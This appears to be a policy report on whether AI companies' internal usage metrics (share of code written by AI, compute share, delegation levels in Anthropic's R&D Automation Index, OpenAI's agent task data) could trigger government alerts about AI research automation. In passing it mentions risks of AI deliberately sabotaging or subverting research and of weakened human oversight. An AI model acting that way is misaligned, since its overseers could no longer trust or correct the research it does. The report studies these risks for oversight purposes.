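# Internal AI Usage Metrics as Triggers for Government Alerts on AI Research Automation

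## What a usage-based alert is

A usage-based alert is a proposed rule that would require an AI company to notify a government once its own use of AI to build new AI passes a set level. The level could be the share of the company's code that AI writes, the share of its research computing power that AI systems use, or the number of AI systems working at once. The proposal is part of a wider debate about AI research automation, the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development. The leading companies already do this every day, and outsiders learn about it mostly from what the companies choose to publish.

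### What AI research consists of

AI research is a cycle of experiments, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which largely means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. They run the experiments, often across many machines that someone has to watch for failures. Then they analyse the results and use them to develop the next ideas. AI can take part at any stage and to any degree. A researcher might only ask a chatbot for hypotheses, while full automation would mean teams of artificial researchers running the whole cycle.

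Current practice lies between these ends, closer to engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an employee of a leading AI company who was using internal tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text that the company's coding agents produced. In this report, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools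 such as a code editor or a compute cluster.

Chan and colleagues count any use of AI to carry out part of the research cycle as automation, while Toner and colleagues reserve the word for use that accelerates progress. Most of the difficulty with usage-based alerts comes from this difference. A company can measure fairly directly how much AI it uses, but governments worry about acceleration, which usage logs don't show.

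### Why a government might want warning

Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern. As AI does more of the research, people understand and control less of it. And if research speeds up, policymakers and the public have less time to notice a new capability and react to it. Chan and colleagues add that faster progress could produce capabilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction before anyone has built the defences, while public institutions adapt no faster than before. They also point out that it would bring AI's benefits sooner and might speed up defensive work, and they leave open whether the net effect would be good or bad. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer an alert to a ban, because an alert does little damage if the acceleration turns out to be harmless.

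Much of this happens out of public view, through internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, including unreleased ones. Researchers often start working with a new model well before customers can. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario of "major strategic surprise", in which research accelerates enormously inside a company and outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that rules that take effect when a company releases a model do not cover its internal use before release, and that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models.

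Experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is. Those at the Georgetown workshop who held strong views fell roughly into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards very advanced systems and the other expecting a plateau. Toner and colleagues found that new data might not settle the matter, since each camp can explain why contrary evidence is temporary. For example, someone who expects rapid progress may see an apparently lasting bottleneck as a tooling problem that somebody will fix next year. Participants still broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios are possible and justify preparing now. An alert suits this uncertainty reasonably well because crossing the level would give a government a reason to look closer, even though it wouldn't prove either camp right.

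The companies have grown more concerned. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for federal law, refers to early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates the development of AI. Anthropic has written that full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor without human help, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (quoted in The Decoder). Waiting for the full form would probably be a mistake. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

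### The five parts of a trigger

Any usage-based alert rule has five parts: a measured quantity, a threshold, a duty to report, a check and a response. For example, a hypothetical law could require a company to alert the government once AI agents took up half of its research compute, the computing power it uses for research and development rather than for serving customers.

The measured quantity would be the agents' share, which the law would have to define precisely. For example, the figure could change a lot depending on whether a large training run launched by an agent counts as the agent's compute, or only the agent's own running time does. The threshold is 50%. The duty to report specifies who must notify which authority, how quickly, and whether the filing is public. However, some workshop participants with government experience told Toner and colleagues that companies already share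 a good deal informally with agencies, and that if reporting became a legal requirement, companies might disclose less on their lawyers' advice.

Someone outside the company then has to be able to check the figure. For example, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR's reviewers concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. They cited the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other problems.

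The last part of a usage-based alert is the government's response, which might be to ask for more detail, send in examiners, or order the company to slow down. The threshold should depend partly on how severe that response is. A low threshold with frequent false alarms is tolerable if an alert leads only to a meeting, but it would be hard to defend if an alert halted a training run.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out the most developed public design for the later parts of the chain. Companies would file confidential disclosures on their research automation every quarter and whenever there is a material change. The government would publish an aggregate report once a year. It could also order what the group calls a for-cause examination, which accredited private verifiers would carry out.

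### Usage, capability and speedup

Triggers differ most in what they measure. Usage metrics measure how much AI a company uses in its research. A usage-based trigger requires an alert when one of these metrics passes a set level, such as half the research compute.

A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do in tests, whether or not anyone has used it for real work. OpenAI's safety framework comes close to this with its "High" threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold when its impact would equal giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

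A speedup-based trigger is met when AI progress is estimated to have accelerated by a set factor. Anthropic's framework includes such a trigger, which is met when two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, are compressed into one. Chan and colleagues quote both companies' thresholds. Each threshold is part of the company's own safety policy, so it is an example of how to draw the line, not of a duty to alert a government.

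Alerts based on usage, capability and research speedup can go off at different times. A company that gives a mediocre coding assistant to every engineer may pass a usage threshold while its research goes no faster. A company that finishes training an outstanding model passes a capability threshold before any researcher has used it. Progress may also double because a new data centre has opened, which would set off a speedup-based alert even though AI had not caused the increase, unless the rule required someone to separate the causes. This is hard to do, because, as Chan and colleagues note, falling compute costs for a given level of performance are one of the more direct measures of progress but do not show whether better algorithms, better data or larger training runs caused them.

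### Three tests for a trigger

These options can be compared on three tests. The first is ease of reporting, which is whether a company can produce the figure at reasonable cost and in a form that means the same thing at another company. The second is resistance to gaming, which is how far a company could move the figure without changing what it actually does, and whether it would want to. Chan and colleagues expect that some companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention, while Toner and colleagues see an incentive to choose what to share to attract investors. Those pressures may push the same figure in opposite directions. The third test is closeness to actual acceleration, which is how confident a government can be that AI progress has sped up when the figure rises.

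The tests conflict with each other. OpenAI concedes that the amount of code its teams generate is relatively easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. It says a measure such as how often agents succeed at researchers' tasks could be more useful but is complex to develop and validate. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, similarly notes that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Bodkin and colleagues quote a survey respondent, an AI researcher, who argued more generally that the more concrete a red line is, the looser its connection to the abstract risk that prompted it.

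The objection that usage metrics are only loosely connected to research automation is strong, but it applies to most regulation. Speed limits are only loosely connected to dangerous driving, and they are still used because police can measure speed. Whether a usage metric tracks research automation closely enough to be useful is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between code, compute and agents.

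### Where matters stand

The closest thing to a list of usage metrics to choose from is a set of 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues published in March 2026. The set is meant for measurement and covers more than usage. It tracks how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, and whether human oversight is keeping up with the need for it. The metrics are divided into four groups according to how a company would collect them.

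| Group | Metrics | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks; AI compared with humans and with mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; misalignment tests; reductions in the compute needed for a given performance | Tests on AI systems |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Questions to researchers |
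| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI subverts research | Monitoring of daily work |
| Organisational | Researcher headcount and performance; distribution of compute; compute as a share of research spending; lists of what AI may do and with what approval | Staffing, spending and policy records |

For each metric, Chan and colleagues discuss what it would show, how feasible it is, where it could mislead and how sensitive the information would be. Usage-based alerts would most naturally use three figures: compute share, the share of code written by AI and the number of agents. The list includes a close counterpart to compute share but omits the other two.

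The set of metrics would also need adapting before it could be used for alerts. Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics work best in combination, which conflicts with triggering an alert on one number. They recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates, and suggest starting with compute distribution, compute's share of spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents. Aggregates would protect commercial secrets, but a government that saw only the industry total could not tell which company had crossed a threshold. Many of the metrics also lag behind the automation they record, and the set contains no alert levels.

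Critics have doubted that the measurements were ready for use in law. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, responded to OpenAI's blueprint by listing metrics for recursive self-improvement among the things that the plan relied on but that did not yet exist. In September, both leading American developers published figures. OpenAI reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday in its research organisation, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI then argued that the law should require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, whereas others favour confidential filings.

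Usage metrics now exist, but a rise in them triggers no action. Bodkin and colleagues noted in October that neither company had proposed thresholds at which its metrics would trigger limits, and asked what value of any such metric would indicate excessive risk. They proposed a test that does not depend on usage figures, in which independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, and work on it would stop if those people could not explain it.

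Legislative proposals from the autumn are stronger than an alert in some respects and vaguer in others. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, so it has no reporting level to set. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*, is closer to an alert. It would allow the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs to development, which could presumably include compute or agents. On that description, the bill does not yet specify what the limits would be, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

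## The share of code written by AI

Code share is the usage metric that AI companies quote most readily in public. It is the number of lines of code that AI wrote in some period, divided by all the lines written in that period. To calculate it, a company has to decide when a line counts as written by AI, which code to include in the total and how long the period is. Different decisions can change the result by tens of percentage points.

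### Attributing a line to AI

For tools that complete a programmer's half-typed line, the code editor logs each suggestion the programmer accepts, and the company credits the accepted text to AI. This method works badly for agents, which write whole files without waiting for anyone to accept each line. For agents, a company can use commits instead. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and a pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared version. An agent may submit commits under its own account, or a person may submit them with a note that an agent wrote the code.

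An agent's own account is much better evidence that it wrote code than a note declaring its involvement. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex*, a page from a service that tracks coding agents on GitHub, treats counts based on agents' own accounts as exact. Counts that rely on declared notes are estimates and can swing by 30 to 40% between measurements. Both are minimums, since agents also write code that carries no trace of them. A company can see far more of its own staff's work than an outsider can see on GitHub, but its records are still incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 essay on how it uses its own models, that its attribution has gaps, which make its published share too low.

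Later edits complicate the count further. Suppose an agent drafts a 100-line function and an engineer rewrites 15 lines before merging it. AI is credited with 85 lines if the company attributes each line to whoever last changed it, but with all 100 if it attributes the whole commit to the original author. The last-change rule can also overstate AI's share. If an engineer writes 100 lines and an agent then renames a variable that appears on every line, all 100 lines count as AI-written.

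Surveys of the wider software industry use even looser wording. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares two of them. The software company Sonar asked programmers and their managers how much of their 2025 code AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and the average answer was 42%. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, asked 200 American technology managers how much of their weekly output AI had generated or significantly refactored (reorganised without changing what the code does). Two thirds chose 51 to 75%. The surveys asked different people about different things, so averaging their results would not give a figure for the industry.

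The loosest definition came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At a company event in October 2025, he said that almost all new code at OpenAI "is written by Codex users", as quoted in techyes' *Almost all new code written at OpenAI today* (2025). Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Under this definition, even code that an engineer typed by hand would count if the engineer also used Codex.

### What the total includes

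The main choice in defining the total is whether to count only merged code. Merged code has gone into the shared codebase, usually after review, and other people's work may depend on it. Researchers also write a lot of code they never merge, such as scripts to plot one result or quickly test an idea. AI writes such code easily and nobody has to maintain it, so including it tends to raise AI's share.

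Even merged code needs filtering before it is counted. When the research group Epoch AI studied 7,524 merged pull requests in the public codebase of Codex, it excluded automated accounts, such as those that update software libraries on a schedule, and wholesale imports of code written elsewhere. One import can contain more lines than a team writes in a month. If a company includes it in the total, AI's measured share drops even if the team uses AI as much as before.

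Anthropic's count has a similar problem. The lines it does not attribute to Claude include code that ordinary software generated automatically, so the human share is smaller than the remainder.

The period over which the share is measured matters because the share has changed so fast. The published figures are for new code, since a share of the whole codebase would barely show recent change. If a company has ten million old lines written by people and adds 200,000 new ones in a month, 84% of them by AI, then AI has still written less than 2% of the codebase. Averaging over a long period also hides recent change, though to a lesser degree. Anthropic's share went from low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months. If the rise was steady, an average of the last 12 monthly figures would have been nearly 30 points below the latest month's figure.

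### The published figures

Google's figures come from a statement by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on April 22, 2026. OpenAI's come from remarks by its executives. Its president, Greg Brockman, made the later remarks at an investor's conference in the spring and added that it was hard to know what percentage of the code AI was not writing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

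Anthropic has published the most detail. Its newest figures come from its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 2 for its planned stock market listing. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated brief on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026.

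| Company | Period | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | "Almost all" | New code by people who use Codex |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | About 80% | The company's code, as its president estimated it |
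| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and attributed to Claude |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase |

The share of code written by AI is clearly rising at Google and Anthropic. Comparisons between companies are much less informative, because a difference in definition could easily produce a five-point gap between Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's May figure measures lines merged to production, while its September figure, at least as the brief describes it, measures contributions, so some of the increase between them may come from the change of unit.

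### One company, several answers

The best-documented dispute about code share concerns Anthropic. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. News articles reported the first, unqualified statement.

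*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that October by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives three estimates. AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone ran once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. These are an outsider's estimates, based on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. They still show that a company could be above or below an 80% threshold in the same month, depending on which code the rule counted.

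To judge the prediction, Redwood Research had to define AI-written code itself. It counted code from the kind of work that employees do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant codebases. It excluded code that models produce during training and code better described as training data. At an AI company, the line between code and training data is fine. Practice environments that an AI generates by the thousand for future models are training data, but an environment that an employee might plausibly have built counts as code. Redwood Research also included code that nobody would have written without AI, provided it was the sort of thing people write, such as a web page for viewing experiment results. A large part of AI's share could therefore be extra code, with people writing as much as before.

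Anthropic later explained part of the discrepancy in the June 2026 essay. The company put the share at over 80% and said its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more were higher because they included scripts and experimental code. Other statements are harder to reconcile with the company's count. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding tool, Claude Code, put the share across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", as Fortune (2026) reported, but four months later the company's count was still only somewhere above 80%.

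Off-the-cuff figures are therefore a poor basis for an alert. Redwood Research recommended that Anthropic publish the number in a formal document, such as the system card that accompanies a new model, and explain how it measured the share and what it included. The stock market filing partly does this, because a company can be liable for false statements in a prospectus. But an alert would still need a precise legal definition, since several of these answers could be true at once.

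### A worked example

Even when everyone agrees which code to count, the share written by AI can depend on the unit. Suppose a firm merges 2,000 commits in one month, containing 200,000 new lines. Agents write 1,200 of the commits and 168,000 of the lines, and people write the rest. The agents' share is then 60% by commits and 84% by lines. If half of the agents' lines and seven eighths of the people's lines are still in use ninety days later, agents wrote 75% of the surviving lines.

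| Unit | By agents | By people | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines merged | 168,000 | 32,000 | 84% |
| Commits merged | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
| Lines still in use after 90 days | 84,000 | 28,000 | 75% |

With a threshold of 80%, only AI's share of merged lines would trigger an alert. If the firm also counted 100,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 95,000 of them written by AI, AI's share of all lines counted would rise to 88%.

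Counting lines of code gives more weight to whoever writes longer code. Counting commits avoids that bias but introduces another, because a one-line correction counts as much as a new training system, and some engineers save their work ten times a day while others save it once. Outsiders can easily count commits on public sites. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude Code made 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, about 2.6 million a week. But a company's internal research code is not public, so this figure shows little about research automation.

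Counting the lines that survive for 90 days comes closest to measuring useful code, because it excludes code the firm soon deletes. But the result arrives three months late, and at Anthropic's average pace in 2025 and early 2026, AI's share would rise another 15 points in the meantime. Survival is also an imperfect sign of quality, because a newer agent may rewrite good code just because rewriting now takes little effort. The older lines then disappear from the count, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

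### Saturation

The share of code written by AI cannot exceed 100%, so it saturates, moving less and less as it approaches that limit even if the underlying change is as fast as ever. A rise from 80% to 95% looks smaller than a rise from 50% to 80%, but it cuts the share not written by AI from 20% to 5%, a drop of three quarters.

The ratio of AI lines to human lines shows growth in AI's output more clearly than the percentage does. At a 50% share, AI writes one line for every human line. At 80% it writes four, at 95% it writes 19 and at 99% it writes 99. If people kept writing the same amount of code, AI's output would have to grow almost fivefold to move the share from 80% to 95%, and about fivefold again to reach 99%. The percentage would therefore level off while AI's output was still rising steeply.

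The leading companies have already passed the obvious thresholds for an alert. Google reached 50% in autumn 2025, and Anthropic had passed 80% by May 2026. A law that set either threshold would trigger an alert from Anthropic on its first day, and no more after that unless it also set higher thresholds. The government would learn from that alert only what Anthropic had already published.

OpenAI reports a share even closer to the limit, with Codex accounting for 99.8% of the tokens that its AI tools produce inside the company each week. Tokens are the chunks of text that language models read and write. The figure excludes human typing, so it shows which AI tool the staff use, not how much of the work AI does. For the average OpenAI worker the share is lower, at more than 85%, because heavy users of Codex produce far more tokens than everyone else and dominate the company-wide total. The share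 of code written by AI could likewise depend on whether a company pools all its lines of code or averages over its engineers.

Code share also nears 100% early in the automation of AI research, the process governments care about. Cherny wrote in January that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. His share could rise no further, though the models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic says that people still choose most of the goals and judge the results, and that they will stop writing code once AI's code is as good as theirs. Code share would then be close to 100% while people still did much of the research, so it would not measure the automation of the remaining work.

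### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to report the share of code not written by AI and set thresholds on that. A rule could require an alert each time this share halves, such as from 20% to 10% and then to 5%. This makes changes easier to see when AI writes nearly all the code, but it also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose that automatically generated code and gaps in attribution add a constant 5% of all lines to the reported share. If people go from writing another 5% to writing none, the reported share falls from 10% to 5%, which is only one halving.

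Anthropic's figures suggest that this problem is already serious. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% was 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. For the third quarter, 金融界 reports more than 45 times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote 90% of that, the remainder was more than 4.5 times the 2024 output. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to be typing several times as much code as before. If the share and output figures cover the same code, either most of the remainder is not handwritten or Claude's real share is well above 90%. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the third-quarter remainder to match an engineer's 2024 output.

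A second option is to track code per person, which has no upper limit. It rose from eight times the 2024 level to more than 45 times in a single quarter, while code share rose from over 80% to over 90%. But extra useful work probably doesn't explain all of a jump that large, and the counting method may have changed. Anthropic already called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and Kwa suggests that AI's code may be more than twice as verbose as a person's. A company could also pad the figure deliberately.

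Evidence from other firms suggests that more code does not mean proportionally more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose with both assistants and agents, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A threshold on code per person would therefore detect an increase in draft code well before the firm's output of finished software rose much, if it ever did.

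Who counts as an engineer is also open to interpretation. OpenAI reports that Codex had become the main AI tool of its legal, finance and recruiting departments by about April 2026. If a lawyer's scripts go into the codebase but the lawyer does not count as an engineer, code per engineer rises without any engineer producing more. The metric also needs a fixed baseline. Anthropic's essay uses 2024 as the baseline for its eightfold figure in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another, although output per engineer was already rising in 2025.

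The fix closest to a government's concern is to count only code for training models and running research. A company's codebase also contains its website, billing system and phone apps, and AI can write all of these without speeding up work on the next model. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French trade report on Anthropic's filing, loses this distinction in its headline, which describes a share of the company's code as a share of Claude's own code. To restrict the count, the company would have to list the parts of the codebase that it uses to prepare training data, train models and test them, and an outside examiner would have to check that the list was complete.

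The restriction makes it more important, though, whether the count includes only merged code. Much of research consists of short experiments that nobody merges, so a count of merged research code would cover the shared training systems but miss a good part of the research itself. Including experimental scripts would cover more of the research, but the share would probably be near its limit already, since these scripts pushed Anthropic's estimates towards 90% in 2025. A company could report the two shares separately, so that the share for code that people still review and maintain would have at least some room to rise.

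## Separating work that AI assists from work that AI is given to do

Two researchers can both have a code share of 90%, meaning that AI wrote 90% of their lines, and still work in very different ways. One starts typing a function, accepts the AI's suggestion, checks it and moves on to the next. The other describes an experiment that would take a colleague a week, hands it to an agent and comes back later to read the results. Only the second researcher delegated the work, meaning that the AI did it largely from start to finish on a high-level instruction.

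Delegation to AI matters more to a government than AI suggestions do. Someone who accepts suggestions still sets the pace and sees each step, while someone who delegates can have several tasks under way at once, including overnight. Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers who give up hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems needed to spot errors.

### Epoch AI's tasks and levels

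To measure delegation, a company first needs a list of the work it could delegate. Economists who study automation usually use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks they involve. Its tasks are too broad for AI research. The first task listed under the closest job is analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty more specific tasks, compiled from earlier studies and brainstorming.

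The list's six categories follow the research cycle. "Decide" covers what to work on and where to put resources, and "design" covers research ideas and engineering plans. "Build" means writing code and assembling datasets. "Run" includes training runs, tests and the upkeep of hardware. Researchers then "analyse" the results and "communicate" them to colleagues. Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic labels these levels AL0 to AL5.

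| Level | Epoch AI's term | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
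| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

One task under "run" is monitoring a training run and fixing it when something goes wrong. Suppose a model's error rate jumps during training. At AL2, the researcher notices the jump, works out that a batch of data is corrupt, and asks an AI to write a script that removes it. At AL3, she asks the AI to go through the logs and suggest causes. She picks the most likely one, has the AI write the repair, and decides herself when to restart. At AL4, she asked an agent the previous evening to monitor the run and fix any problems. The agent notices the jump, finds the bad batch, writes the repair, and prepares a restart from the last good checkpoint. She approves the restart.

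AI wrote the whole repair script in all three cases, so code share is 100% at every level. The levels differ in who noticed the problem, who diagnosed it and who chose the remedy.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic used this scale to measure its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result, the R&D Automation Index, and figures on how the company oversees agents and allocates compute.

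For each week of July, Anthropic took a 20% sample of its research staff and used internal work records, Slack messages and other documents to list their tasks, about 15,000 in all. It sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, puts the number of categories at the finest level at 378, an average of about 40 sampled tasks each. Anthropic then kept the categories fixed. Redrawing them every month could have changed the index even if nobody had changed how they worked.

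Next, a Claude model acting as a research agent investigates how staff do each kind of work and how much of it AI does. A separate Claude model, the judge, uses this evidence to assign a level from AL0 to AL5.

The index put 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Between 64% and 74% was therefore at AL3, where a person still directs the work closely.

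If Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose steadily between early 2025 and May 2026, it was already nearly two thirds in February, when Claude led almost none of the research work. Anthropic would therefore have crossed a 50% threshold on code share before it was delegating much research to Claude, whereas by August it was only about halfway to a 50% threshold on AL4 work.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk in moving from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take research. Epoch AI's definition of AL4 requires only that AI complete most of a task from a high-level request, and that task could be monitoring a run. The AL4 share could therefore rise substantially because of "build" and "run" tasks while people still made every choice under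 "decide". A government that wanted warning of the change Wheatley describes would need the index broken down by category.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through the February and August figures gives an AL4 share of a little over 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which often describes the spread of a new technology, gives more than 90%.

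### What the agreement figures establish

Anthropic compared the judge's ratings with those of its staff. The judge and the staff chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Pairs of staff chose the same level only 35% of the time.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by favouring middle ratings, so higher agreement may not mean that the judge is more accurate than they are. Suppose three employees rate a task AL2, AL3 and AL4. No two of them agree, but a judge that answers AL3 matches one of them exactly and is within one level of the other two.

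The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The index places nearly all the work between AL2 and AL4, so a judge that answered AL3 every time would almost always be within one level of the right answer. One-level errors also matter a great deal for an alert, because a trigger set on AL4 work depends on telling AL4 from AL3.

Errors between those two levels need not cancel out. Suppose 20% of the work is at AL4 and 70% is at AL3, and the judge puts one in ten tasks from each group into the other. It wrongly removes 2 percentage points from AL4 and adds 7, so it reports 25% at AL4. The February result is somewhat reassuring. If a good part of the work was already at AL3 by then, a judge that often mistook AL3 for AL4 would have reported more than 1% at AL4.

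The low agreement among staff is harder to explain. Pairs of staff gave the same rating 35% of the time, but two people assigning levels at random, in the proportions the index reports for August, would match about half the time. Either the staff spread their ratings over the levels more widely than the judge did, or the comparison covered an unusual mix of tasks. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and a law that used the scale would need far more detailed definitions, with worked examples for each level.

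The comparison supports the view that the judge applies the scale roughly as Anthropic's staff do, but it does not show that the staff are right. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. The comparison also does not show whether the 542 categories cover the work or whether the research agent found the relevant evidence. Missing evidence would probably make AI's part look larger than it was, because agents leave extensive logs, as Chan and colleagues note, while a researcher who settles the direction of a project over lunch may leave no record.

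It is also awkward that a Claude model grades figures about its own maker. According to 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean forum for AI programmers, outside verification would require a method that all companies share and a check of the grading model by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators could have a different model grade the same evidence, if they can do so without passing confidential records to a competitor.

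### OpenAI's record of tasks and interventions

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list, but to classify its coding agents' output tokens by type of research work. In January 2026, most of these tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs.

This analysis shows what agents spend their effort on, but not what share of all research they do, because it leaves out the work people did themselves. Token counts are also a poor measure of influence. An agent may need 50,000 tokens to repair a data pipeline and 50 to recommend dropping a project. Only a tiny share of OpenAI's tokens goes into high-level planning, which could mean that people still make the plans or that agents give short advice that people usually follow.

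OpenAI's data on task outcomes measure delegation more directly. For each task that researchers gave to agents, an AI classifier estimated how long it would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

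That figure helps show how far an agent can go alone, which the index shows only indirectly. A task can include interventions and still be at AL4, because a person still corrects the work at that level. An intervention could be a one-word confirmation or a rescue after an hour of wasted effort, and both count the same.

The share of tasks with an intervention also depends on how long the tasks are. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of needing help for each hour of human work that a task represents. It will need help at least once on 34% of four-hour tasks and 57% of eight-hour tasks, although its reliability per hour is the same. If researchers give better agents longer tasks, the share could rise while the agents improve. Interventions per hour of equivalent human work would be a better basis for a threshold.

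OpenAI excluded cases from the data when the classifier could not determine whether the agent had succeeded. These probably include a lot of open-ended research, where even the researcher may not know for months whether an idea was good. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so a rise in the success rate could mean that agents got better or that staff learned which requests to avoid.

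Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that the requests moved to. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence does not depend on a classifier, and it suggests that agents have taken over work that colleagues used to do, at least in technical support.

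Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are hard to compare because the companies use different methods. Anthropic estimates the share of its research work that AI leads, while OpenAI estimates how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Anyone writing a rule for both companies would have to decide whose work counts before setting a threshold.

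### Run length, approvals and permissions

A simpler sign of delegation is how long an agent works before a person steps in. Companies can measure this from their logs without using a model to judge anything. But run length depends on the agent's speed as well as the size of the task, so an agent that does the same job twice as fast has runs half as long.

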